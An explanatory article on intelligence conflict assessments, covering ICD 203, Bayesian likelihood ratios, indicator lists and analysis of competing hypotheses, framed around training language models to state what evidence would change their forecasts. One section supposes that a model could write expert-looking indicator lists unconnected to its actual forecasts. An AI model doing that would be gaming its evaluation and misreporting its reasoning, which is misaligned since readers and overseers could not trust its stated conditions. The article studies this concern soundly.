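# Training AI models to state what evidence would change their conflict assessments

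## Conflict assessments and the requirement to say what would change them

A conflict assessment is a judgment, with a probability and a time limit, about whether a war, attack or escalation is under way or will happen. Intelligence analysts write these assessments for governments. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write them too. Readers have trouble checking an assessment before its time limit runs out. One old remedy is to make the writer state in advance which observations would change it, and American intelligence analysts work under a rule like this. It is much less clear whether anyone can train a language model to state such conditions and then change its assessment accordingly when the evidence arrives.

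Take an invented case. It is 1 March, and the army of one country, Arvenia, has massed on the border of another, Belmark. An analyst writes:

> An invasion within 60 days is unlikely.

A second analyst, who holds the same view, writes:

> An invasion by 30 April is unlikely (25%). This assumes that the troops on the border are there for the exercise Arvenia has announced, which ends on 20 March. If field hospitals with stocks of blood arrive behind them, the estimate rises above 50%. A call-up of railway reservists would also raise it, and trains loading to take units home after 20 March would lower it.

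A reader who has only the first version can agree, disagree or wait, and waiting won't settle much, since "unlikely" is compatible with either outcome. With the second version, she can order satellite pictures of the rail yards. If she has heard that the exercise is a cover story, she knows which part of the argument her information weakens. On 27 March she can notice that no trains have come. If the field hospitals turn up and the analyst still puts the chance at 25% in the next paper, she can ask why.

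The sentence about field hospitals is a falsification condition, which is a stated observation that would move an assessment past a given point, here 50%. The term is slightly too strong, because armies also take field hospitals to large exercises, so their arrival would not refute the hypothesis that the troops will go home. A hypothesis here is one of the competing explanations or outcomes that an assessment weighs. The trains and the reservists are indicators, which are observable events, listed in advance, whose appearance or absence helps show which hypothesis is true. How far any of these observations should shift the 25% depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if an invasion is coming divided by its probability if one isn't.

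### Directive 203

The American rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Its current text is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. It replaced a 2007 version. The directive contains nine "tradecraft standards", or standards for working methods, and three of them call for indicators.

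Under Standard 2, which covers uncertainty, analysts should explain what they don't know and how the gaps affect the judgment, and "as appropriate" identify indicators that would alter the level of uncertainty. In the Arvenian case, a decision to admit foreign observers to the exercise might be such an indicator, because the observers would learn whether the exercise was real.

Standard 3 is about distinguishing evidence, assumptions and judgments. ODNI defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion based on intelligence, analysis and assumptions. An analyst should state an assumption when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and should explain what follows if it is wrong. The analyst should also, as appropriate, identify "indicators that, if detected, would alter judgments," which is the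 clause closest to a falsification condition.

Under standard 4, analysts should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when uncertainty is large or when an improbable event would have grave results. An invasion judged 25% likely fits that description. Analysts should also identify indicators that would affect the likelihood of those alternatives. This clause omits the words "as appropriate", which makes it the firmest of the three, at least as written.

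None of the three clauses requires as much as the second Arvenian analyst did. ODNI does not ask analysts to say how far an indicator would move the judgment, or in which direction, so "Changes in Arvenian logistics would alter this judgment" would be acceptable. Standard 7 requires analysts to explain how a new judgment differs from earlier ones or is consistent with them, and under a general standard on objectivity they should not cling to old judgments when events call for a change. But no clause requires them to link that explanation to the indicators in the earlier paper. An analyst could list five indicators in March, see three of them, keep the same judgment in April, and still comply with the letter of the directive by noting that the judgment is unchanged and giving some reason.

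ODNI is stricter about words for probability. To express likelihood, an analyst "must" use a term from one of two parallel sets, in which each term has a fixed range.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
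| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

So "unlikely" in the bare Arvenian sentence covers a range from one chance in five to nearly one in two. A reader who took it to mean one in twenty would greatly underestimate the risk. An analyst could also double the estimated risk of war, from 22% to 44%, and still call it "unlikely". A falsification condition that names a percentage captures changes that the official vocabulary doesn't show.

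ODNI also separates likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the basis for a judgment is. The 25% might rest on dozens of well-placed sources or on two blurry photographs. Analysts may not state both likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. Low confidence suggests that new reporting could easily change the estimate.

Analysts may not follow these standards closely. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments estimates that a "tiny percentage" of them used the ICD 203 scale, and proposes replacing its seven categories with four. The former analyst also objects that the scale requires hair-splitting to within five points, but this is true only of the two end bands, and four of the seven are 15 or 25 points wide. The estimate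 is one person's recollection and concerns the probability words, not the indicators. The US Department of Defense Inspector General (2023) found that, during the COVID-19 pandemic, new analysts at several military intelligence centres and at US Cyber Command had received no training in the standards.

The wording seems to have survived 2025 and 2026 so far. Technical amendments after 2015 dealt with annual training and the ombudsman who hears complaints about bias, and did not change the indicator clauses. In April 2026, ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included ICD 203, but a notice said the office's policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction", so a new text could appear at any time. Congress amended the law on yearly training in December 2025 and kept its reference to ICD 203 "or successor directive". The amended text, which lapses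 in December 2027, is in Counsel Stack's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, an online copy of the statute with its notes. In July 2026, the former CIA analyst Curlee (2026) described the directive as in force in *What They Want to Hear*, but pointed out that the director can rewrite it and that it binds analysts, not the leaders who suppress their work.

### Two failures and a law

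Indicator lists are much older than the directive. In *Foresight — and Hindsight*, the 9/11 Commission traced them to the decades of work on surprise attack that followed Pearl Harbor. According to the Commission, the methods from that period had four elements in common: analysts think through how an attack might come, identify the "telltale indicators" of the most dangerous possibilities, and collect intelligence on those indicators where they can; the government then puts up defences that would deflect the attack or at least set off an earlier warning. In this older use, indicators mainly help collectors decide where to look. Indicators can also serve as a check on analysts, who commit in writing to what would change their judgment, and this is the use that matters for language models.

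September 11 and Iraq were the two failures behind the present rules. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction that searchers never found. Curlee recounts that fabricated reports from a source code-named "Curveball" and a disputed claim about aluminium tubes reached the public, while the dissents stayed classified.

In December 2004, the U.S. Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which ordered the new Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", also called red-team analysis, of their own conclusions. It also ordered regular reviews of finished intelligence to check whether analysts had described the quality of their sources, expressed their uncertainty properly, separated evidence from assumptions and judgments, and included alternative analyses where appropriate. Those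 four items reappear, in the same order, as the first four tradecraft standards of ICD 203. The Act's sections on analysis don't mention indicators, which ODNI added.

They also do not mention structured analytic techniques, although some accounts say the Act made these compulsory. A structured analytic technique is a written procedure that makes an analyst's assumptions, alternatives and evidence explicit. Examples include indicator lists and analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst rates each item of evidence against every hypothesis and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. A May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, credits the underlying framework to Cold War figures such as Sherman Kent and Richards Heuer, who thought analysts were as prone to bias as anyone else. The Act required the results that these techniques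 were supposed to deliver, so using them was the obvious way to show compliance. This leaves room for a problem the same article raises, that tradecraft can become a performance for the bureaucracy. For example, an analyst can satisfy a reviewer with an indicator list that never influenced the analyst's own thinking.

### The same demand on a language model

That worry is greater for a language model because of how developers train it. In the first stage, pretraining, a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. The collection almost certainly includes published assessments and tradecraft manuals. A model can therefore learn to write indicator lists that look good but have no connection to its own forecasts.

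Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grade may come from a person, another model, or the facts, such as whether Arvenia invaded by 30 April. The training does not directly optimize for anything the grade leaves out.

The context is the text given to the model when it answers: the question, any documents, and the conversation so far. The training cutoff is the date when a model's training data end, so information about later events has to come from the context. If a crisis ended before the cutoff, the training data may include its outcome, which makes the model's "forecast" of that crisis hard to interpret.

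The context also allows a test that nobody can run on a human analyst, who would remember making the first forecast. An experimenter can ask a model for its assessment and what evidence would change it, then start again from the same materials with one report added, such as a report of field hospitals on the Belmark border, and see whether the probability changes.

Forecasting researchers already have good ways to grade the probability itself. A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about one in four of the events they give 25% happens. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, but the Brier score can grade a single one. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If Arvenia doesn't invade, the 25% forecast scores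 0.25², or 0.0625. If Arvenia invades, it scores 0.75², or 0.5625.

Neither measure covers the rest of what the second analyst wrote. If the analyst had given only the 25%, without the assumption, the field hospitals or the trains, the score on 30 April would be the same. A model could have an excellent Brier score even if the conditions it gave for changing its assessment were worthless, and reinforcement learning on the Brier score alone would give it no direct incentive to improve them.

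The conditions therefore need their own tests. The first is whether a model can name observations that separate one hypothesis from another. The second is whether that evidence, once in the context, would move the model's probability as far as it had stated. The third is whether training can improve either ability. Success on one doesn't guarantee success on the others. A model might list field hospitals, as a military historian would, and then stay at 25% when a report of field hospitals comes in. It might also jump to 60% on a rumour that it never listed. Training that rewards expert-looking lists could leave both faults in place, and a model that had learned to follow its own list exactly would still go wrong whenever the list was bad.

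## What makes evidence able to change an assessment

A list of conditions is bad if its observations would turn up whichever hypothesis were true. The philosopher Karl Popper considered an observation informative if the hypothesis forbids it. In the Bayesian account, an observation is informative if it is more probable under one hypothesis than under its rival. The term "falsification condition" comes from Popper's account, but the Bayesian account fits forecasts of war much better.

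### Refutation and single events

Popper wanted to separate science from theories that can explain anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he complained that no conceivable human behaviour could contradict psychoanalysis, and he held that observations support a theory only if they were made in an attempt to refute it. Such an attempt requires people to agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. Requiring analysts to state in advance what evidence would change their assessments has the same purpose.

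Popper's logic depends on an asymmetry: no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. This works for universal claims, which rule something out everywhere and always. A conflict assessment is about a particular country and period. Without a date, "Arvenia will invade Belmark" is more like "unicorns exist", an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't rule out a unicorn somewhere else, and a quiet April doesn't rule out an invasion in May. The time limit of 30 April makes the claim refutable, but only on 1 May, when the forecast is no longer needed.

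An analyst could try to get a refutation earlier by adding a law, such as "no army invades without field hospitals". But if satellites then found none, she could always say that the hospitals were camouflaged. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made this objection about physics. Nineteenth-century astronomers explained the odd orbit of Uranus by supposing another planet, and they found Neptune where Newton's theory put it. Lakatos argued that if they had found nothing, they would have blamed the atmosphere or a belt of asteroids before they rejected Newton's theory. Popper accepted that in practice a single conflicting observation is never enough to refute a theory.

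He also thought that astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and that societies are neither. He expected science to offer mostly conditional predictions, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". A falsification condition has the same form, except that Y is a change in somebody's estimate.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Evidence seldom clinches the case for a hypothesis, wrote the CIA analyst Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, and usually only moves it up or down the scale of probability. The rule for how far it should move appears in a later article by Zlotnick, *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*:

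posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

In a variant of the Arvenian case, with made-up numbers, the chance of an invasion by 30 April is 20%. The only rival hypothesis is a coercive build-up, or bluff, in which Arvenia masses its army to frighten Belmark into concessions but never crosses the border. Satellites would spot forward field hospitals with probability 0.7 if an invasion is coming and 0.1 if Arvenia is bluffing. If satellites spot the hospitals, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.1, or 7, and the odds of an invasion rise from 0.25 to 1.75, or a probability of about 64%. If they don't, the ratio is 0.3/0.9, or one third, and the probability falls to about 8%.

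An invader almost has to mass troops, say with probability 0.99, but a bluffer would probably do it too, say with probability 0.9. The ratio is 1.1, so seeing massed troops raises the estimated probability of invasion only from 20% to about 22%. The most alarming thing on the border is therefore very weak evidence of invasion, although an analyst using ACH would rightly score it as consistent with invasion. The CIA's Office of Political Research did this kind of calculation on real reports in the 1970s. In a worked example from Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, Israel's finance minister says that the country's economic situation is one of war and scarcity. An analyst judges this statement 99% likely if Israel is planning an offensive against Syria within 30 days and 80% likely if it isn't, so the probability of an offensive rises from 10% to 12%.

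The rule also shows how strong evidence must be to move a probability past a given threshold. Going from 20% to 50% means raising the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, which takes a likelihood ratio of at least 4. Reaching 50% from 5% takes a ratio of at least 19. The analyst who started at 25% and wrote that field hospitals would take her above 50% implied a ratio above 3, even if she never calculated it. A reader can dispute that ratio by asking whether field hospitals are more than three times as likely before a war as before a large exercise.

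Weak indicators can add up. Three indicators with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would have a combined ratio of 8 and raise a probability of 20% to 67%, but only if they are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. Field hospitals and the trucks that carry their tents are effectively one piece of evidence, so an analyst who multiplies both ratios counts it twice.

The likelihood ratio also depends on the rival hypothesis. Zlotnick first supposes that a deployment of troops to a border is twice as likely before a war as otherwise. Later he describes a big power that has already threatened its small neighbour, put forces on alert and spread heavy propaganda. These events have ruled out ordinary peace, so "no invasion" can now only mean strong pressure short of invasion. Troop movements are almost as likely under such pressure as before an invasion, so their ratio falls to about 1. Zlotnick adds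 that evidence near the climax of a crisis often looks telling only in hindsight. A condition such as "troops massing would change this assessment" should therefore name the rival hypothesis, because massing troops help distinguish a planned invasion from peace but do little to distinguish it from a bluff.

In the CIA's experiments, analysts judged only the likelihood ratios, and a computer updated the odds. Zlotnick thought this would free analysts from defending positions they had already taken. Critics objected that analysts would never agree on the numbers. Zlotnick replied that they disagree anyway, and that ordinary prose hides the disagreement.

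Schweitzer's office issued periodic reports of this kind on a possible North Vietnamese offensive, Sino-Soviet hostilities and an Arab-Israeli war. He found that the calculated odds moved towards "no hostilities" sooner than the analysts' intuition did. None of the three happened while the reports ran, so the project couldn't show whether the method would have warned of a real attack.

Popper's refutation is an extreme case in this scheme, in which an observation has zero probability if the hypothesis is true. Schweitzer told analysts never to enter a zero. Once a hypothesis's probability reaches zero, no later evidence can raise it, so a single mistaken report could permanently rule out the true hypothesis.

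### Expecting to be wrong in both directions

Before anyone looks, the chance of seeing field hospitals is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 22%. So there is a 22% chance that the estimate will rise to 64% and a 78% chance that it will fall to 8%. Weighted by those chances, the two results average 20%, the original estimate. The average equals the original estimate for any prior and any likelihoods. If an analyst knew that tomorrow's evidence would on average raise her estimate, she would have reason to raise it today.

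Suppose an analyst puts the chance that Arvenia will invade at 20%. She says that finding field hospitals would raise her estimate to 64%, and that finding none would raise it to 25%, because it would show how carefully Arvenia is hiding its preparations. Each answer sounds reasonable alone, but together they are incoherent. Her current estimate should be an average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each finding is, and any average of 64% and 25% is at least 25%. She is treating every possible finding as support for her suspicion, the mistake Popper accused psychoanalysts of making. We can detect this mistake before anyone knows whether Arvenia will invade. A reader can run the same check on a language model by asking what it would conclude from each possible finding.

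This analyst should expect her estimate to fall somewhat most of the time, with a smaller chance of a big rise. These expectations can be coherent even though the two moves differ in size and likelihood.

### Choosing what to look for

Collecting intelligence costs money and can put people at risk, so someone has to decide which observations are worth making. Decision theorists call the worth of an observation its value of information, a concept that *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (Robinson, 2021) traces to work by Howard in 1966. On this view, information is worth having only if it could change a conclusion or a decision. Suppose Belmark will mobilise if the chance of invasion reaches 50%. A search for field hospitals has some value to Belmark because one of its two possible results would trigger mobilisation, while another count of the massed troops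 has no value because no result would.

An analyst with no particular decision to make can compare indicators by how far searching for each one would move the estimate, averaged over the possible results of the search. The third row of this table adds an extreme indicator, an intercepted order to attack.

| Observation | Probability if invasion | Probability if bluff | Estimate if seen | Estimate if not seen | Average shift |
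|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massed troops | 0.99 | 0.9 | 22% | 2% | 3 points |
| Field hospitals | 0.7 | 0.1 | 64% | 8% | 19 points |
| Intercepted attack order | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 98% | 20% | 0.6 points |

The attack order has a likelihood ratio of 200, far above anything else in the table, but waiting for it is almost useless. It would appear in about one in 250 such crises, and its absence leaves the estimate at 20%. An analyst or a language model could easily list many indicators like this with little risk of having to revise the assessment. A good falsification condition needs both a high likelihood ratio and a fair chance of occurring if the assessment is wrong.

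Robinson, of the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, warns against measuring a finding's value by how much certainty it adds, because of the risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to select information that supports what one already believes. In the Arvenian case, finding field hospitals would make the analyst less certain, since 64% is closer to an even chance than 20% is, while finding none would make her more certain. If findings were scored by added certainty, the one result that ought to alarm her would score lower. Robinson therefore counts information as valuable when it changes the conclusion. The objection is sound for scoring a single finding, but weaker for scoring a search over both possible results, because looking for field hospitals does reduce uncertainty on average.

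### Deadlines and absent evidence

Time limits make hypotheses testable. Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, gives an example from August 1969, which was whether the Soviet Union would try to destroy China's nuclear capabilities within the next month. Indicators need dates too, because an indicator's absence is evidence only to the extent that it should have appeared by now. If an army that means to attack on 28 April brings up its field hospitals in the last two weeks, their absence on 5 April is weak evidence. If the chance of seeing them by that date is 0.2 under invasion and 0.03 under bluff, not seeing them lowers the estimated probability of invasion only from 20% to 17%. If they are still absent in late April, the estimate falls to 8%.

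Failing to see something is also evidence only if someone looked for it. If cloud hides half of all field hospitals, a sighting still has a ratio of 7, because cloud is as likely to hide an invader's hospitals as a bluffer's. But a failure to see any now lowers the estimate only to about 15%. Schweitzer compares absent evidence to the dog that didn't bark in the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze". News and intelligence reports mostly describe events, so analysts rarely get a report that nothing happened. His office partly solved this by adding an item to the list, when it seemed necessary, for the probability under each hypothesis that only these events would occur and that analysts would see them.

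A lack of visible activity can still mislead analysts, who often expect signs to multiply as an attack approaches. The warning analyst Grabo writes in *Strategic Warning* that, in her experience, there is often a lull instead, because the big movements are over and the final preparations are hard to see. In October 1950, while United Nations forces drove north through Korea, China did nothing visible for weeks after warning that it would intervene. The American warning committee took the delay as a sign that China had probably decided against intervening. Within a week, UN troops were in contact with Chinese forces.

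Attackers also miss their own deadlines. Grabo cites a study of 162 operations with planned dates, in which about 44% started late, 5% early and 51% on time. Hitler is said to have postponed his attack on Western Europe 29 times. Hans Oster, a German counterintelligence officer, gave the Dutch nearly every date correctly, but they ignored the last one. So if rain delays the Arvenian invasion from 28 April to 3 May, the forecast of an invasion by 30 April is false, but anyone who concludes on 1 May that the danger has passed is making the same mistake as the Dutch.

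Schweitzer describes two ways to set the time frame for a question that runs for months. With a fixed deadline, the shrinking time left may itself be evidence. A sliding window, such as "within the next 30 days", moves forward each day, so old evidence comes to refer to a period that has passed. His office dropped the older items and recalculated from recent ones. Zlotnick explains why with an example from the summer of 1962, when Soviet leaders said publicly that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed them had no reason to treat this as a permanent promise, because governments change their minds.

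### When the other side knows the list

Now suppose the Arvenians know that foreign analysts look for field hospitals, and that when they bluff they set some up half the time. The probability of seeing hospitals under bluff is now 0.5 instead of 0.1, so the likelihood ratio drops from 7 to 1.4, and a sighting raises the estimate only to about 26%. Seeing no hospitals is also weaker evidence than before, and lowers the estimate only to 13%. An analyst who doesn't know about the staging will still raise her estimate to 64% after a sighting and report that an invasion is more likely than not, which is what the bluffers want.

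An invader has the opposite interest and will hide the hospitals. If it reduces the chance of detection from 0.7 to 0.2, the ratio is 2 and a sighting brings the estimate to 33%. Grabo observes that armies can almost never conceal large deployments completely, while orders, staff conferences and last issues of ammunition involve little that an outsider can see. This makes falsification conditions hard to write, because visible signs, such as massed troops, tend to fit bluff as well as invasion, and the signs that would distinguish the two are often easy to hide. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses the attack on Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 to make a related argument, that military planners should not plan to wait for an unambiguous warning.

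Some indicators are harder to fake because faking them is more wasteful or disruptive. A bluffer can put up tents cheaply but might not stockpile blood, which spoils, or call up railway reservists, which disrupts the country's own trains. Planting a false attack date requires no such preparations, and Grabo counts it among the simplest deceptions. She notes that for at least a year before June 1950, American intelligence received about one report a month that North Korea would attack on a particular day, and she suspects that most or all of these reports may have been planted. By the time of the real attack, the warning for June carried no more weight than the others.

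Analysts also have to judge whether a report is true, and Zlotnick points out that their view of the hypothesis affects that judgment. Those who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to put missiles in Cuba found it easy to disbelieve refugees who said they had seen some. This is a kind of double counting, because the low prior is used a second time as a reason to doubt the witness.

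Public warnings cause a different difficulty. In 1962 President Kennedy said repeatedly that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. He hoped to deter the shipment, so his words might have lowered the odds that missiles were coming. A mechanical Bayesian might raise the odds instead, reasoning that a president is more likely to say this when missiles are on the way. Zlotnick suggests that for such evidence the analyst should imagine even odds before seeing it and judge directly what the odds would be afterwards. He admits that this gives up much of the method's detachment, because the analyst is again judging the hypotheses themselves.

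### Iran, 1978

Even when nobody is deceiving them, analysts sometimes hold a belief that almost no evidence could count against until it is too late. In 1978 protests spread across Iran against the Shah, its American-backed monarch. Lim writes in *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran* that as late as August, the CIA judged that Iran was not even in a "prerevolutionary" situation. The following month, the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the Shah was likely to stay in power for the next ten years, but his regime fell early in 1979.

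In *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis mid-1977*, a review of the failure for the CIA, Devlin and the political scientist Robert Jervis (1979) found that the analysts' optimism rested partly on a belief that the Shah would use force if the threat became serious. The belief was plausible, because he had put down protests by force in 1963 and his army was loyal. But it also implied that if he had not cracked down, the threat could not be that serious. His restraint therefore reassured the analysts, and the unrest could grow very large without making them reconsider the belief.

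Both a strong ruler who saw no need for force and a weak one who would never dare to use it could be expected to show restraint in the spring of 1978. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and the analysts should have hardly changed their assessment. They also expected a crackdown, if it came, to work. Anyone who would have found both restraint and a crackdown reassuring was breaking the averaging rule, like the analyst who raises her estimate whether or not she finds field hospitals.

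The Shah did use force in September, when he declared martial law and troops killed about 300 demonstrators in Tehran. But his generals had to persuade him, and a month of relative quiet afterwards helped to sustain the optimism. The wave of strikes in October, especially in the oil industry, finally changed minds, because soldiers who could disperse a crowd had no way to make strikers produce oil. Other analysts concluded from the Shah's concessions that he had lost the will to act. On 9 November the CIA stated that his delay had greatly reduced his chances of preserving the dynasty's former powers, a warning that was based on good evidence but came late.

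Devlin and Jervis do not say that better analysts would have foreseen the revolution. The Shah had swung between repression and concessions and had committed himself publicly to liberalisation, and the United States was urging restraint on him. These were early signs that he might not act, but they stand out mainly in hindsight, and none was conclusive. The two reviewers also warn against drawing too much from one failure, since agencies hold post-mortems on the disasters they missed and seldom on false alarms. An analyst's belief may also be true even if evidence is unlikely to change it.

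They criticize the analysts for writing no paper on whether the Shah would crack down, and for not telling readers that disproof would probably arrive only when the situation was already grave. That delay alone put an "inherent limit" on how confident anyone should have been that he would crack down. They also wanted analysts to make sharp, explicit predictions, because the contrary evidence came in bit by bit and analysts could easily miss that events unthinkable a year before were now happening. In May 1978, for example, an analyst could have written that if the riots had spread to more cities by the end of August and the Shah was still holding back his generals, she would no longer count on him to use force.

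## Analysis of competing hypotheses and indicator lists: procedure and test results

An analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) should end with a written commitment like the one about the Shah's generals. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised the technique for colleagues with particularly difficult problems. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) complained that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop looking if it does. They usually find plenty of support, but much of that evidence would fit other answers equally well.

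### The eight steps

In step 1, a group of analysts with different backgrounds lists the possible hypotheses before anyone judges how likely they are. Heuer tells them to discard a hypothesis only if evidence counts against it, and to keep those that merely lack support. His main example is deception, because an opponent who deceives well leaves little evidence of it. In 1998, American intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer argues, plausibly but after the fact, that analysts using ACH would have listed the hypothesis that India would test and was hiding the preparations, and would have asked whether they could expect to see any evidence if it were true.

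In step 2 the analyst lists evidence and arguments, including her own assumptions and things that should have happened but haven't. In step 3 she draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. She then takes one item at a time and marks it consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant under each hypothesis. The aim is to find diagnostic evidence, whose likelihood ratio is far from 1. Heuer compares undiagnostic evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but hardly helps a doctor decide which illness it is.

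He illustrates this with an invented matrix on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement about retaliation gets the same mark under every hypothesis, because he might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are more likely if Iraq is planning an attack, so they help separate the hypotheses.

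In step 4 the analyst rewords the hypotheses where necessary and removes evidence that doesn't distinguish between them. In step 5 she judges the hypotheses by working down the columns and trying to disprove each one. The hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. In step 6 she asks which few items of evidence the conclusion depends on, and what would follow if they were wrong or if the other side had planted them. In step 7 she reports how likely each hypothesis is, including the ones she rejected, and explains why she rejected them.

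In step 8, the analyst identifies "milestones", future observations that would suggest events are taking a different course. Heuer says that naming them in advance tells readers who follow the situation what to watch for, and makes it harder for the analyst to explain the observations away if they occur. He gives this step one paragraph and doesn't say how strong a milestone should be or how far it should move the estimate. Analysts could use the matrix to find milestones, since any possible future event that would get very different marks under different hypotheses is a candidate, but Heuer doesn't make that connection explicit.

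### Counting only the minuses

Later versions of ACH replace the pluses and minuses with a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst adds up the negative ratings and ignores the positive ones. The following example uses invented ratings for Arvenia to show how this could go wrong.

| Report | Invasion | Bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Field hospitals with blood arrive | 2 | 0 |
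| Army evacuates border villages | 2 | 0 |
| Ammunition moves forward | 2 | 1 |
| Railway reservists called up | 2 | 0 |
| President leaves for a week abroad | −2 | −1 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** |

The bluff hypothesis has the smaller total against it, so an analyst who follows the rule concludes that Arvenia is bluffing. The four reports that point to an invasion do not affect this conclusion. But if those reports are independent and each is only twice as likely before an invasion as during a bluff, while the president's trip is four times as likely during a bluff, the combined likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 ÷ 4, or 4 in favour of invasion. That would raise the estimated probability of invasion from 25% to 57%.

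The total also depends on how freely an analyst uses −2. Suppose three analysts agree that five reports count mildly against invasion and that three others count somewhat more heavily against a bluff. All three analysts rate the first five reports −1 each, so invasion totals −5. The first analyst rates the other three reports −2 each, which gives bluff a total of −6, and concludes that invasion is more likely. The second rates two of them −2 and one −1, which produces a tie. The third uses −2 only for evidence that would be nearly impossible if the hypothesis were true, so she rates all three −1, gets a total of −3, and concludes that Arvenia is bluffing.

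Heuer called the count of minuses only a rough ranking and said that the analyst, not the matrix, must decide. He also suggested that some analysts might prefer to enter in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. These probabilities are the inputs to a likelihood ratio. The critics' best objection therefore applies more to the version of ACH that agencies teach and software carries out than to Heuer's original text.

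### Assumptions and indicator lists

The key assumptions check, another common technique, expands on step 6. Analysts write down their conclusion, list everything that must be true for it to hold, and ask why they believe each item and what could make it false. The second Arvenian analyst did a small version of this when she wrote that her 25% estimate was based on the assumption that the troops had come for the exercise. Asking what could make an assumption false often produces a falsification condition. The check also catches beliefs that analysts don't think of as evidence. In Heuer's Iraqi matrix, the strongest mark against one hypothesis comes from an assumption, not a report.

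The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents such techniques as a way to deal with incomplete, ambiguous information and the limits of the human mind. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) recommends indicators, or "signposts of change", to analysts who have covered the same country for a long time and might overlook a series of small changes. Devlin and Jervis described the same danger in their review of the failure in Iran. The Defense Intelligence Agency also tells analysts that using more techniques will give them more confidence in their assessments. Heuer says ACH commonly has the opposite effect, leaving analysts less sure of what they thought they knew. Either effect, if real, is desirable only when it corrects excessive doubt or confidence.

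For each hypothesis, analysts list the events they would expect to see if it were true, then check this indicator list at regular intervals. Randolph Pherson, who wrote later handbooks with Heuer, gives five criteria for a good indicator. Someone must be able to observe it and keep collecting information on it. It must be valid, meaning relevant to the outcome and inconsistent with at least some of the alternatives. It must be reliable, so that different observers would record the same thing, and stable, so that analysts can compare one month with the next. It should also be unique, measuring one thing and pointing to only one outcome.

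Field hospitals do well on the first four of Pherson's criteria. The fifth, uniqueness, would exclude them if applied strictly, because armies also take field hospitals to exercises. It would also exclude almost everything else that a satellite can see on a border. A likelihood ratio handles this better because it can give weight to an indicator that isn't unique. Pherson's criteria are also pass-or-fail, so a reader can't tell from a list that meets all of them whether one sighting should move an estimate by two points or by forty.

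Warning analysts used indicator lists for decades before these handbooks appeared. Grabo (1972), who worked in the American warning system, describes it in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*. A committee from several agencies issued a weekly report on possible hostile action by communist states, and from 1954 a permanent staff, the National Indications Center, did the research for it. Analysts had once drawn up their lists informally, but by 1972 specialists across the agencies negotiated them, and the United States, Britain and Canada had agreed on joint lists.

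Most weeks the report contained little, and Grabo compares it to insurance. She doesn't mention another advantage of the routine, which is that an analyst who goes down a fixed list every week has to notice when an expected indicator, such as field hospitals, still hasn't appeared.

Grabo considers the record of the indicator-list method "demonstrably good" and says that analysts who used it correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of June 1950 and China's intervention in the Korean War. Her evidence is thin. By her own account, the two groups working on indications in the spring of 1950 expected aggression "in one or more areas", which is hard to count as a forecast of an attack on South Korea. Their informal reports probably never reached policymakers, and the official warning committee still misjudged China that October. She gives no count of false alarms. Some analysts evidently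 saw the danger, but it's hard to know how much the lists helped them.

### Experiments on ACH

Researchers have tested ACH much more carefully, although they started late. In a study for the Joint Military Intelligence College, Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared it with less formal approaches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that he found "significant advantages". Others describe the result as mixed because ACH helped analysts solve one problem but not a second.

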